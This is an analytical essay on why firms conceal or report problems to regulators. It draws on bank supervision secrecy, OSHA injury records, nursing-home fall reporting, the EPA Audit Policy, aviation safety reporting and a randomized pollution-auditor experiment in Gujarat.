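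Regulators issued more orders after the law and intervened sooner. According to figures Chicago Booth gives from the July 2020 draft, a bank at the 75th percentile for non-performing assets was 1.48 times more likely to receive an order than one at the 25th before the law, and 1.75 times more likely afterwards. The orders also became harder to read and 46% longer, and contained more boilerplate, so the public gained less information than one would expect from the number of orders.

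Regulators seem to have cared about their public image. In counties with more newspapers per head, they were 40% more likely to issue an order than before the law and intervened 31% faster. This supports Mehran and Spatt's view that publicity pushes supervisors to act, at least for formal orders.

Banks that received an order in the later period, when orders were public, were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than those that had received one under secrecy, and they failed almost nine months sooner. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute this to depositors withdrawing their money. If they are right, *m* can be large, and runs are a real danger for banks already in serious trouble. But closing a hopeless bank early can save the Deposit Insurance Fund money, so a quicker failure is not always worse.

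The changes are hard to attribute to publicity alone because the same law changed many other rules, and the savings and loan crisis could have led regulators to act sooner and depositors to withdraw money anyway. *Observing Enforcement* considers the crisis and competition as alternative explanations. The newspaper comparison helps because the crisis alone does not explain why regulators' behaviour changed more where more people could read about it. But the comparison concerns regulators, so it does less to rule out other explanations for the estimates of bank failure.

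None of these results measures candour. Regulators issue enforcement orders after examiners have found a problem, and the study has no data on what bankers told examiners beforehand. Regulators relied more on publicly observable signals once orders were public, which could be indirect evidence that bankers had stopped confiding in them. Regulators may instead have wanted grounds for an order that newspaper readers could check. This second explanation fits the newspaper results better, but the study's evidence does not rule out the first.

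### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held large amounts of long-term securities and relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit. The securities lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. When depositors began to doubt that the bank could repay them, they withdrew their money very quickly.

Much of the loss was public, though not easy to see. A bank may leave a bond on its balance sheet at its original cost if it says it intends and is able to keep the bond until it matures. If Tarrow paid $100 million for bonds now worth $85 million and classed them as "held to maturity", its balance sheet would still show $100 million, and the $15 million loss would appear only in the notes. If it classed them as "available for sale", the balance sheet would show $85 million. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, note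 that Silicon Valley Bank classed a large part of its securities as held to maturity.

Depositors could not see the bank's ratings or its examiners' criticisms. Mehran and Spatt cite congressional testimony that the bank's supervisors struggled to do their job for more than 18 months before the failure. They read a history of its ratings, published only after the bank collapsed, as a sign that the examiners were confused and indecisive. They also cite an estimate that the bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022, about six months before it failed.

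Publishing ratings in 2022 would probably not have given depositors much warning. Gopalan and Granja studied the confidential ratings that supervisors gave banks that year. After interest rates began to rise, supervisors lowered the rating for sensitivity to market risk at about 16% of the banks most exposed to higher rates, compared with 8% of the least exposed. These downgrades began in the second quarter, by which time most banks had already disclosed substantial losses on their securities. The composite rating did not respond significantly to this exposure. Supervisors were not noticeably more likely to downgrade banks that depended on uninsured deposits, though some of these estimates are imprecise. They also did not give much weight to losses on bonds held to maturity until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

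So a depositor could have learned more about these risks from the notes to the accounts than from the composite rating, had it been published. Mehran and Spatt concede that full disclosure would probably not have helped, because the supervisors' assessments were inadequate. The episode gives more support to the argument that secrecy hides supervisors' failures than to the argument for market discipline. It is poor evidence on whether secrecy makes banks more candid, because the loss was already in the notes and examiners did not need a banker to tell them about it.

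### The OCC's proposal of August 2026

The OCC now thinks its rules favour secrecy too heavily. In *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin sent on 3 August 2026 to the banks it supervises, it announced a proposal to relax them. The bulletin doesn't change the rules, and the OCC's list of bulletins up to 13 November includes no final rule, so the existing restrictions were still in force then.

The proposal would let a bank share confidential supervisory information without first asking the OCC in six situations, provided that sharing was necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. The recipients would be:

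- the bank's affiliates, such as its parent company;
- US firms that provide services to it;
- a candidate for a senior executive post, one at a time and with the board's approval;
- up to three potential partners in a merger, once they are negotiating in good faith;
- those partners' US lawyers and consultants;
- non-profit bodies that combine anonymised information from several banks for publication or, in the case of trade associations, for advocacy.

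Most recipients outside the bank's own group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. None of the six would let a bank publish its rating. The OCC would also remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules. It would normally release records at least 25 years old on request, because it thinks disclosure after so long is very unlikely to discourage candid discussion. Conti-Brown had asked for a delay of years but said he would accept decades.

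The exception for mergers could start a small version of the unravelling. At present Tarrow can tell a potential buyer that the law forbids it to show its examination report without permission. Under the proposal it could show the report, and a buyer who was refused would suspect the worst. Tarrow would then have to share the report almost every time, and a problem it had admitted to its examiners could lower the price. Under the OCC's safeguards, the two sides could not mention the information in their contract, so a buyer could not put pressure on the examiners by making the deal conditional on a better rating. A buyer could still offer less after reading the report.

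The OCC is considering another exception that would let banks share this information with each other, and it raises a similar concern. It asks whether banks would pressure one another to disclose the information, which would make them less candid with examiners. For mergers, it judges that the benefits outweigh that risk, because a buyer who knows about a bank's problems is better prepared to fix them. That may well be right, but a bank that hopes to sell itself would have another reason to withhold information during its next examination.

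If the OCC adopts the rule and the other agencies do not, researchers with access to confidential records could finally compare banks under different secrecy rules. They could check whether national banks that expect to merge start reporting fewer problems before examiners find them, while similar banks under the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not.

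## When a firm's own records decide whether it is inspected

Bank examiners can compare a bank's filings with the loan files behind them. Regulators with many more firms to watch often can't do that, so they use firms' own reports to decide where to send inspectors or what grade to publish. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator uses reported injury rates to pick sites for inspection, and the federal government gives nursing homes star ratings based partly on figures the homes report themselves. Researchers have checked both sets of reports against other records and found that they leave out a lot.

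### From an injury to an inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules for private employers in 29 states, and the other states run their own programmes. Employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, unless they are in an exempt industry. An injury belongs in the log if it leads to time off work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. At the end of the year, the employer enters the log's totals on a summary form, which many employers must send to OSHA.

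OSHA uses the summary to calculate a rate, which is how many cases per 100 full-time workers led to days away, restricted duties or a transfer. Suppose a furniture factory has 200 full-time workers and 12 such cases in a year, so its rate is 6. If three of the cases are missing from the log, the rate falls to 4.5. If a clerk overstates hours worked by 25%, it falls to 4.8 even though every case is in the log. The rate also falls to 4.5 if the factory does what OSHA wants and prevents three of the injuries by fitting better guards on its saws.

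OSHA chose sites this way from 1997 to 2014 and resumed in fiscal year 2019. The current rule, OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), took effect in May 2025 and expires after two years unless OSHA replaces it. It covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees, and OSHA draws up four lists of them:

- workplaces with high rates in 2023, using one cut-off for manufacturers and another for everyone else;
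- workplaces whose rate was at least twice the private-sector average in 2022 and kept rising from 2021 to 2023;
- a random sample of workplaces with low rates, to check whether their figures are accurate;
- a random sample of workplaces that failed to send the required summary.

Inspectors then examine the whole workplace and read three years of its logs. Without the last two lists, an employer could avoid these inspections by reporting a low rate or nothing. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that employers filed summaries for only 35% of the workplaces that met the criteria in 2016 and 46% in 2018. GAO also reported that OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers in 2019 that might not have filed, and mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. OSHA cited 255 employers for not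 filing between December 2017 and September 2019.

Most employers have only a small chance of being inspected under the programme. OSHA carried out 652 of these inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, which is about one a year for every 1,200 of the 459,000 workplaces that GAO estimated should have filed for 2018. The true chance is higher in states where OSHA does the inspecting, and much higher for a workplace on the high-rate list, but an employer with a middling rate is still unlikely to be inspected.

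The reported rates still seem somewhat useful. OSHA found more violations per inspection at these sites than in its other scheduled inspections outside construction, though about as many serious ones. It did not publish separate results for the four lists, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the injury rates.

### How many injuries are missing

Each year, OSHA audited the injury logs of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 workplaces it classed as high-hazard. For 2003 to 2005, a contractor found the records more than 90% accurate.

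GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) explains why those audits could miss a lot. Inspectors mostly compared one set of the employer's records with another. Interviews with workers were the only source that did not come from the employer, but inspectors held them in only about half of the audits and usually spoke to fewer workers than the procedures recommended. The audits also came late. Someone injured in January 2007 might not meet an inspector until the autumn of 2009, by which time many workers had left or forgotten the details. Some inspectors told GAO that they rarely learned about unrecorded injuries from these interviews.

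Other checks have found more errors. In a review from the late 1980s, GAO reported that about a quarter of the employers in two studies had under-recorded injuries or illnesses, though no study it reviewed gave a reliable national estimate. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* cites research in Washington State in which 90% of employers failed to record injuries correctly for a national survey. OSHA found violations at close to half of the sites in a special programme of recordkeeping inspections from 2009 to 2012, according to Fagan and Hodgson (2017).

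That last figure is probably higher than a random sample would have produced. According to ISHN's *Employee interviews to be part of OSHA's recordkeeping scrutiny campaign* (2009), OSHA designed the programme around its expectation that workplaces with low reported rates would have the most unrecorded injuries. All three figures also count employers with errors, not missing injuries, so an employer with one mistake in a log of 50 entries may count the same as one that records nothing.

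Comparing logs with workers' compensation claims should give a better count of missing injuries, but the two systems use different definitions, so a mismatch need not mean that anyone did anything wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the national survey, traced some mismatches to claims that involved no days away from work and claims that came in after the end of the year.

Some of the errors are simple mistakes. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* examines the summaries that employers filed from 2016 to 2022 and removes about 13% of entries a year as apparent errors. Removing them greatly reduced total employees and hours worked, but reduced injury cases by less than 2.5% on average. This pattern looks more like bad typing than an effort to hide injuries. But the method only catches implausible entries, so it can't detect injuries that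 nobody entered.

### Pressure on workers and clinicians

Many injuries may be left out of the record before anyone at the company decides what to write in the log. For its 2009 report, GAO surveyed a representative sample of physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat workplace injuries. The margin of error was at most seven percentage points.

| What clinicians reported | Share |
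|---|---|
| Workers feared discipline for reporting an injury or illness | 67% |
| Company officials pressed the clinician to play down injuries or illnesses | 53% |
| Workers pressed the clinician to do so | 47% |
| Officials or workers asked for inadequate treatment that would keep a case out of the log | More than a third |
| Pressure on clinicians had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of records | 44% |
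| Company officials' misreading of the rules had at least a minor effect | 41% |

Clinicians come under pressure because the line between first aid and medical treatment often determines whether a case goes in the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until he found one who would certify that first aid was enough. That manager was deliberately concealing an injury, but the log will look the same when a clinician honestly believes that a cut needs only a bandage. A clerk may also leave out a case in the mistaken belief that only injuries eligible for compensation belong in the log, an error that researchers told GAO does occur.

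Workers have their own reasons not to report injuries. Some employers require a drug test after any reported injury, even without any sign of drug use. Others give prizes when a site has few recordable injuries, so a worker who reports a sprained back may deprive her colleagues of a prize. Of the clinicians surveyed, 72% thought such schemes encouraged safe work, but more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes failed to report injuries because of them. Among clinicians who had been pressured by workers, 61% knew of such schemes at the sites they served, compared with 41% of other clinicians. The schemes may not have caused this pressure, because employers may introduce them where injuries are most common.

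An employer can't conceal injuries that its workers never report to it, much as a bank can't conceal an appraisal it never ordered. The employer may have designed its bonus scheme to reduce injuries and be pleased with the results. An auditor who compares the injury summary with the log will find that they agree, because the unreported injuries appear in neither.

### What the inspection trigger adds

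Employers in the United States had reasons to leave injuries out of their records long before OSHA's current targeting rule. Higher injury rates raise their workers' compensation premiums and can make them lose contracts, especially in construction. These were the main employer motives that people described to GAO in 2009. GAO pointed out that inaccurate records also let dangerous employers avoid inspection, but its survey did not measure how much that motive mattered.

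The most direct test of the trigger comes from a procedure introduced in late 1981, when federal inspectors, and those of several states, began to check a plant's injury records on site before deciding whether to inspect it. A plant could avoid a full inspection by showing them a log with few injuries. The procedure did not cover every state or industry, which gave researchers a comparison group. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* compares changes in reported injury rates before and after 1981 at 3,059 uninspected manufacturing plants. Depending on the statistical model, reported rates fell by 5% to 14% at plants that might face a records check, relative to the others. At the furniture factory, that would mean one or two fewer cases in its log of 12.

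The estimate comes closer than most of the banking research to isolating the effect of a trigger on what firms report. But it measures reported injuries, and some of the drop may have come from plants becoming safer. The states and industries that used the procedure may also have differed from the rest in ways the models did not account for. If even half of the drop was underreporting, the trigger did distort the records, though by much less than the gaps researchers have found in nursing homes' reports of falls.

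The 1981 procedure also gave a plant a stronger reason to cut its reported rate than the current rule does. An inspector at the plant could decide from its log whether to inspect. Today an employer with a low rate stays off the high-rate list but can still be randomly selected from the low-rate list. The effect on reporting is therefore probably smaller now, although nobody seems to have measured it.

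Firms that are caught may also face a weaker penalty. GAO reports that an April 2012 court decision effectively limited the time OSHA has to cite recordkeeping violations. Auditors who start work two years after an injury may find an omission that OSHA can no longer cite.

### From a fall to a star rating

For nursing homes, the main consequence of a bad figure is a lower public rating. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal Medicare health insurance programme, has rated homes from one to five stars since 2008 and publishes the ratings on Nursing Home Compare, now part of its Care Compare website. Each home's rating starts with its stars from on-site inspections, and Chief Healthcare Executive reports that only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five stars at this stage. CMS then adds or subtracts stars for staffing and measures of care quality,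 both of which came from the homes' own reports in the years that researchers studied. Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service* explains that a home with an average three stars from inspectors could therefore end up with five.

The stars affect how many residents a home attracts. Brookings (2016) cites research by Werner and colleagues in which one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

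Suppose a nursing home resident falls and breaks her hip. The home sends her to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare. The home's staff must also record the number of falls with major injury she has had on a standard assessment form, the Minimum Data Set. CMS uses these entries to calculate the home's published fall rate. If a nurse enters zero, the published rate omits the fall, but the hospital's bill still records it.

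Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for nursing homes with suspiciously good reports by combining the ratings of 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 with financial data and patients' complaints. They used homes that showed no sign of inflating their figures to build a model of the rating a home could plausibly earn. They then applied the model to the other homes and flagged any whose rating was above the highest it predicted, according to NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017). They found that between 6% and 8.5% of homes had probably inflated their ratings, and that homes' self-reported measures had little correlation with their inspection results.

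This method cannot prove that a particular home lied, because some homes may have been better than the model predicted. It also misses a home that hides a few falls without getting an implausibly high rating. The result is best read as a rough count of the most suspicious homes, and it gives little information about how many falls went unreported.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, used hospital bills to count major injury falls that nursing homes had not reported. They began with nearly 88.7 million Medicare admission claims from 2011 to 2015. They narrowed these to claims for major injury falls among residents who fell in a nursing home and went to hospital from there (UChicago Medicine, *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website*), and counted only residents who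 returned to the same home after treatment. The homes had reported only 57.5% of the resulting 150,828 falls (Healthcare Finance News), so about 64,000 were missing from the data behind the public Nursing Home Compare website.

Honest disagreement about what counts as a major injury probably explains little of this gap. The form defines one as a broken bone, a dislocated joint, or a head injury with altered consciousness or bleeding around the brain. The home had sent the resident to hospital and taken her back, so someone there should have known what happened.

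### Concealment or careless records

That leaves concealment and failure to record, which are harder to tell apart. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that for-profit homes and homes in chains failed to report falls most often. This is what one would expect if some homes were protecting their revenue, but they might also have had too few staff to fill in the forms properly.

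HHS OIG also found that homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls it examined. This is partly because leaving out a fall lowers the published rate, whatever the reason for the omission. If one home has four serious falls and reports them all, while another of the same size has six and reports three, the second will look safer. The finding is therefore strong evidence that a low published rate is a poor indicator of safety, but weaker evidence that homes are hiding falls on purpose.

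Three other results suggest that carelessness accounts for a good part of the gap. The first concerns short-stay residents. At the time of a later study, *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, the website published a rate of serious falls only for long-stay residents, so a home trying to protect that rate had less reason to hide a short-stay resident's fall. Yet HHS OIG found that homes failed to report falls more often for short-stay residents than for long-stay residents. The two studies may cover different rules and years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

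Sanghavi and colleagues also found that homes were far less likely to report falls by Black, Asian and Hispanic residents than falls by white residents. Every fall counts the same in a home's rate, so the rating gives a home no obvious reason to report some residents' falls less often than others'. The gap may reflect differences between homes, for instance in staffing levels and record-keeping.

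The third result, described in *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, comes from comparing an older version of the form with residents' medical charts. The two agreed in only 65% of cases on whether a resident had fallen in the previous 30 days, and in 75% for the longer period before that. Since both records came from the home, many of the mismatches were probably mistakes in copying from one to the other.

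Homes underreport bedsores as well as falls. The later study by Sanghavi's team found that homes had failed to report about 40% of hospital stays for serious falls and 32% of those for severe bedsores, according to HealthDay. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reports that homes that reported a larger share of their long-stay residents' falls tended to report a smaller share of their bedsores, which is the opposite of what we would expect if some homes were simply more candid than others.

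For several years, homes faced little extra scrutiny when inspectors found false reports. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Advisory Board (2021), found that inspectors had written up about 5,700 homes for misreported data between 2017 and 2019, more than a third of all US nursing homes. Nearly 800 of them had high overall ratings. Federal auditors did not then look more closely at the rest of the data those homes had submitted. Under the earlier model, this lack of further scrutiny gave homes little reason to check their figures.

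The research on inflated ratings has led CMS to take steps to improve the accuracy of self-reported data, according to *Xu Han, PhD, Assistant Professor of Information, Technology, and Operations*, a Gabelli School of Business profile published by Han's own university. The problem with falls remains. HHS OIG asked CMS to make the fall data complete and accurate, and to consider whether the same methods could improve other measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations but has not carried them out yet, and the inspector general expects an update in January 2027.

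Nursing homes left out a large share of serious falls when the main threat they faced was a worse public grade. Heavy underreporting can therefore occur without an inspection trigger, and removing the trigger would not by itself make injury records accurate.

### What carries over to banks

The size of these gaps does not carry over to banks, because there is more room for honest disagreement over loan losses than over falls. A broken hip has already happened, and a hospital has billed somebody for treating it. Tarrow's expected loss of $20 million is a forecast, and a careful banker could honestly put it at $15 million. A researcher would therefore find it harder to say how much of its losses a bank had failed to report.

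Bank supervisors also have much better access than OSHA. OSHA audited the logs of about one in 500 high-hazard workplaces a year, whereas examiners visit every bank and can question loan officers while the loans are still on the books. Fear of scrutiny should therefore distort a bank's filings less than it distorts an employer's log, if examiners check the right files.

But loan files are the bank's own records, so matching them is limited evidence that a call report is accurate. The same is true of an injury log that matches the employer's other papers. A bill from a hospital with no stake in the home's rating exposed the missing falls. Bank examiners have some outside records too, such as recent sales of similar buildings and other banks' estimates for the same borrower. An appraisal that Tarrow ordered is less independent, since a bank could shop around for an appraiser as that manager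 shopped around for a clinician.

Honest reports can also attract attention to banks. Suppose a rival with the same office loans sets aside the full $20 million while Tarrow sets aside $8 million. OCC staff who look for large losses in call reports will notice the rival first, and if they choose which loan files to read the same way, Tarrow's officers may never have to explain their figure. OSHA guards against this mistake by sampling low-rate workplaces at random. A bank supervisor could do the same by reading some randomly chosen loan files at banks whose filings look clean.

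## What makes firms report more

In the reporting inequality, reading loan files at random raises *p*, the chance of discovering a hidden loss, while leniency towards firms that come forward lowers *s*, the burden of the scrutiny that follows a report. Both give firms more reason to report. US bank supervisors have recently concentrated on lowering *s*, as environmental and aviation regulators have for decades. The best experiment targeted *p* by changing how factories in India got their pollution auditors.

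### The Federal Reserve's credit for self-identified problems

In April 2026 the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division gave banks a new reason to look for their own problems. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told staff to treat certain problems that a bank has found on its own as non-binding supervisory observations, instead of as matters requiring attention (MRAs) or the more urgent matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs). The memo they replaced, Aiken and Williams' *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025), contained no such principle.

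If a bank identifies a deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, and staff judge the repair reasonable, staff will "presumptively" make an observation. That word leaves staff free to issue an MRA anyway, but Guynn and Williams do not explain when staff should do so. They also list no exceptions, such as for a deficiency that the bank created deliberately, hid for a year or had already promised to fix.

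The presumption covers only deficiencies that would otherwise justify an MRA or MRIA because they threaten the bank's safety and soundness. *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, extends it in one takeaway to violations of law and enforcement actions, but the Federal Reserve's wording includes neither.

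This limits what the principle could do for a bank like Tarrow, even if the Federal Reserve supervised it. Guynn and Williams reserve these MRAs for deficiencies that have done significant financial harm or create a significant probability of it. They write that a loss would clearly be large enough if it left the bank less than well capitalized or quickly drained a significant amount of its cash. Tarrow's missing $12 million would do neither, since it would lower the bank's capital ratio only from 12.5% to about 12.1%. Examiners might therefore make only an observation, regardless of who found the shortfall, and the presumption would add nothing. The presumption would not help with Tarrow's inaccurate call report either, because that is a violation of law.

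The principle does not protect a bank's rating. Part of the $4 million that scrutiny would cost Tarrow comes from an acquisition that would stall if its rating dropped. If an MRA made up $1.5 million of that total, avoiding it would lower *s* to 2.5, just below the 2.6 threshold under which Tarrow reports.

Guynn and Williams also do not explicitly require the bank to tell the Federal Reserve anything. Tarrow could find a problem, start to repair it quietly, and claim the credit only if examiners came across it. The principle therefore rewards a bank for looking for problems and repairing them, which is valuable because a discount for reporting alone often doesn't make looking worthwhile. But it may not bring supervisors many more reports. It could improve a bank's internal records, since a dated memo would help Tarrow prove that it had found the problem first.

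### What the OCC offers instead

The OCC, which does supervise Tarrow, asks banks to disclose more but promises them less in return. Its August manual for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), counts a problem as self-identified only if the bank discovered and disclosed it before the OCC identified it.

| Terms | Federal Reserve, April 2026 | OCC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the bank disclose the problem first? | The memo does not require it | Yes |
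| What does the bank gain? | A presumption that it will receive an observation and no MRA | "An important consideration" when examiners decide on corrective action |
| What about repairs? | The bank must start promptly, and staff must find the repair reasonable | Examiners consider how far repairs have reduced the risk of harm |
| What about violations of law? | The presumption does not cover them | A bank can self-identify one, but that does not make it less serious |

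An OCC examiner can still issue an MRA for a problem the bank reported, and will label it "self-identified". For a substantive violation of law, the examiner must then list any corrective steps the bank has not yet completed. A bank that has already fixed the problem would have less left to do. If the problem was a financial weakness, the bank might avoid the MRA altogether, because the fix may have made material harm unlikely. Tarrow might get much the same result from either agency, but the OCC's decision would depend more on the examiner's judgement.

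Two other instructions in the manual affect candour. The first lets examiners require a bank to hire an independent consultant to search its past records only if they lack confidence in its managers, if the bank has taken steps to conceal the problem, or in other exceptional circumstances. Since consultants are expensive, this adds to the penalty for concealment. The second could discourage candour because it requires examiners to name, whenever possible, the people responsible for the problem behind an MRA. A loan officer who tells an examiner about the office loans may get the bank some credit and then be named in a letter to its board.

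### Confessing to the environmental regulator

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let companies avoid most of the penalty for a violation if they disclose and fix it under its Audit Policy. The 2000 version of the policy gives a company 21 days from discovery to disclose the violation and normally 60 days to correct it. The company must also disclose the violation before an inspection, a lawsuit or a whistleblower would probably have exposed it. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify, and neither do repeats of the same violation at the same site within three years.

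EPA penalties generally have one part that reflects the seriousness of the violation and another that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule. Suppose these are $400,000 and $100,000. A company that meets every condition owes at most the $100,000. If it meets every condition except that it found the violation by chance rather than through a systematic search, it gets 75% off the first part and owes up to $200,000. A systematic search therefore earns the company an extra $100,000 discount.

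Companies seem to use the policy mostly when regulators are already scrutinising them. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Turning Themselves In*, an earlier version of the study, found more disclosure at facilities that regulators had recently inspected or penalised, and at those that an EPA initiative had singled out for closer scrutiny. The natural interpretation, given in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007), is that firms report violations when they fear being caught.

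These results fit the predictions that firms report more when they are more likely to be caught, and that a firm already under close inspection has less to lose by admitting another problem. But the facilities that regulators choose to inspect probably have more violations to disclose, and an inspection can alert managers to violations they had not recognised. Some of the extra disclosures may therefore reflect worse records or better knowledge rather than greater fear of being caught.

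The earlier version of the study also compared two kinds of state law. Immunity laws spare a company the penalty for a violation that it discloses, while audit privilege laws let it keep its audit documents out of court. The study found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that privilege did. This doesn't show that privilege has no effect, but it suggests that companies care more about what the regulator will do to them than about who else will read their records, which is relevant to the case for secrecy in bank supervision.

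### Whether a confession predicts better behaviour

A regulator that goes easier on firms that report their own violations assumes that those firms are trying to obey the rules. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that this assumption was reasonable under the Audit Policy. Regulators moved enforcement resources away from firms that disclosed violations, and those firms went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

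Better compliance figures are ambiguous on their own, because inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations. Abnormal events that release toxic pollution are a more useful measure. Toffel and Short's 2008 draft, which concentrated on the Clean Air Act, found that these events declined at facilities that had committed to police themselves. But those facilities may have been improving before they reported their own violations, and managers who volunteer for the programme may be more conscientious than those who do not.

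The average in the 2008 draft also combines facilities with very different results. Those with clean past records had fewer toxic releases after they joined, and regulators rewarded them with what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday". Among facilities with poor records, the researchers found no significant improvement and no significant reduction in scrutiny. Disclosure was useful information about firms that already looked good, but regulators did not let it outweigh a bad history, and the later performance of firms with poor records suggests that the regulators were right.

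Toffel and Short argue that because any firm can easily claim to be law-abiding, the claim is an informative signal only if a badly run firm would find it too burdensome to make. Many voluntary programmes fail this test. EPA's WasteWise programme, for example, let companies join through a short online form and then choose how much to spend. A review they cite found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did no better than other firms. Disclosing a violation demands more, since the firm has to admit the violation and fix it.

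The effect of a reward on reporting therefore depends heavily on what a firm must do to earn it. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program exempts workplaces from routine inspections if they maintain thorough safety programmes and low injury rates. The injury-rate requirement gives employers another reason to leave injuries out of their logs. Under the Audit Policy, by contrast, a company earns leniency only if it reports a violation.

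### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation regulators go further and separate the people who study mistakes from those who could punish them. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA's rules forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

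Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and descends below the altitude the controller assigned. If she files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension, even if it learns about the error from radar, though it may still record a violation. To qualify, she must have made the mistake inadvertently, and the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes and events that reveal a lack of competence or qualifications.

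Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program. A small committee, typically with members from the airline, the FAA and the employees' union, reads each report and usually responds with training or a change in procedure. The committee does not accept reports of intentional disregard for safety, crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification. These exclusions keep the programme from sheltering reckless staff, but they also give a pilot who took a shortcut on purpose little reason to report it.

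These systems protect the person who made the mistake, whereas banking supervisors mostly give the bank credit for reporting. They also let people report to someone who will not rate their employer. A bank examiner cannot easily fill that role, because the examiner who hears about a weak loan also helps set the bank's rating.

A large number of reports does not show that people are reporting everything. As with bank restatements, the same total can come from very different numbers of problems: 300 reports could be 30% of 1,000 altitude errors or half of 600. The reported errors may also differ from the unreported ones. A pilot has a strong reason to file for the waiver if she thinks a controller noticed her mistake, but less to gain if she thinks nobody did. Firms under the Audit Policy likewise disclosed more violations when inspectors were near.

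An airline can estimate how much its crews leave out of their reports by comparing them with flight recorder data, which show an unstable landing approach whether or not the crew mentions it. Hospital bills similarly revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A regulator can raise the chance of discovery without sending more of its own inspectors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a scheme introduced by the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and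 sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

The scheme had formal safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants outside the reform reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, whereas an honest audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

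The researchers took all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 into a reformed system and left 240 in the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
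- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked readings at plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the results. Particulates are small airborne particles, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The bottom two figures for the reformed system are the gap in the usual system minus the estimated effect of the reform.

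| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits showed compliance than rechecks did, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution by auditors, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

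In the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but the rechecks did not, which is hard to explain unless auditors made up readings. If plants had been cutting emissions just enough to comply as cheaply as possible, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster. Auditors also seem to have made up readings for plants with emissions well below the limit, perhaps because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

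The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues can rule out that it simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked in both systems at once. These audit firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed terms than under the usual system, where plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor.

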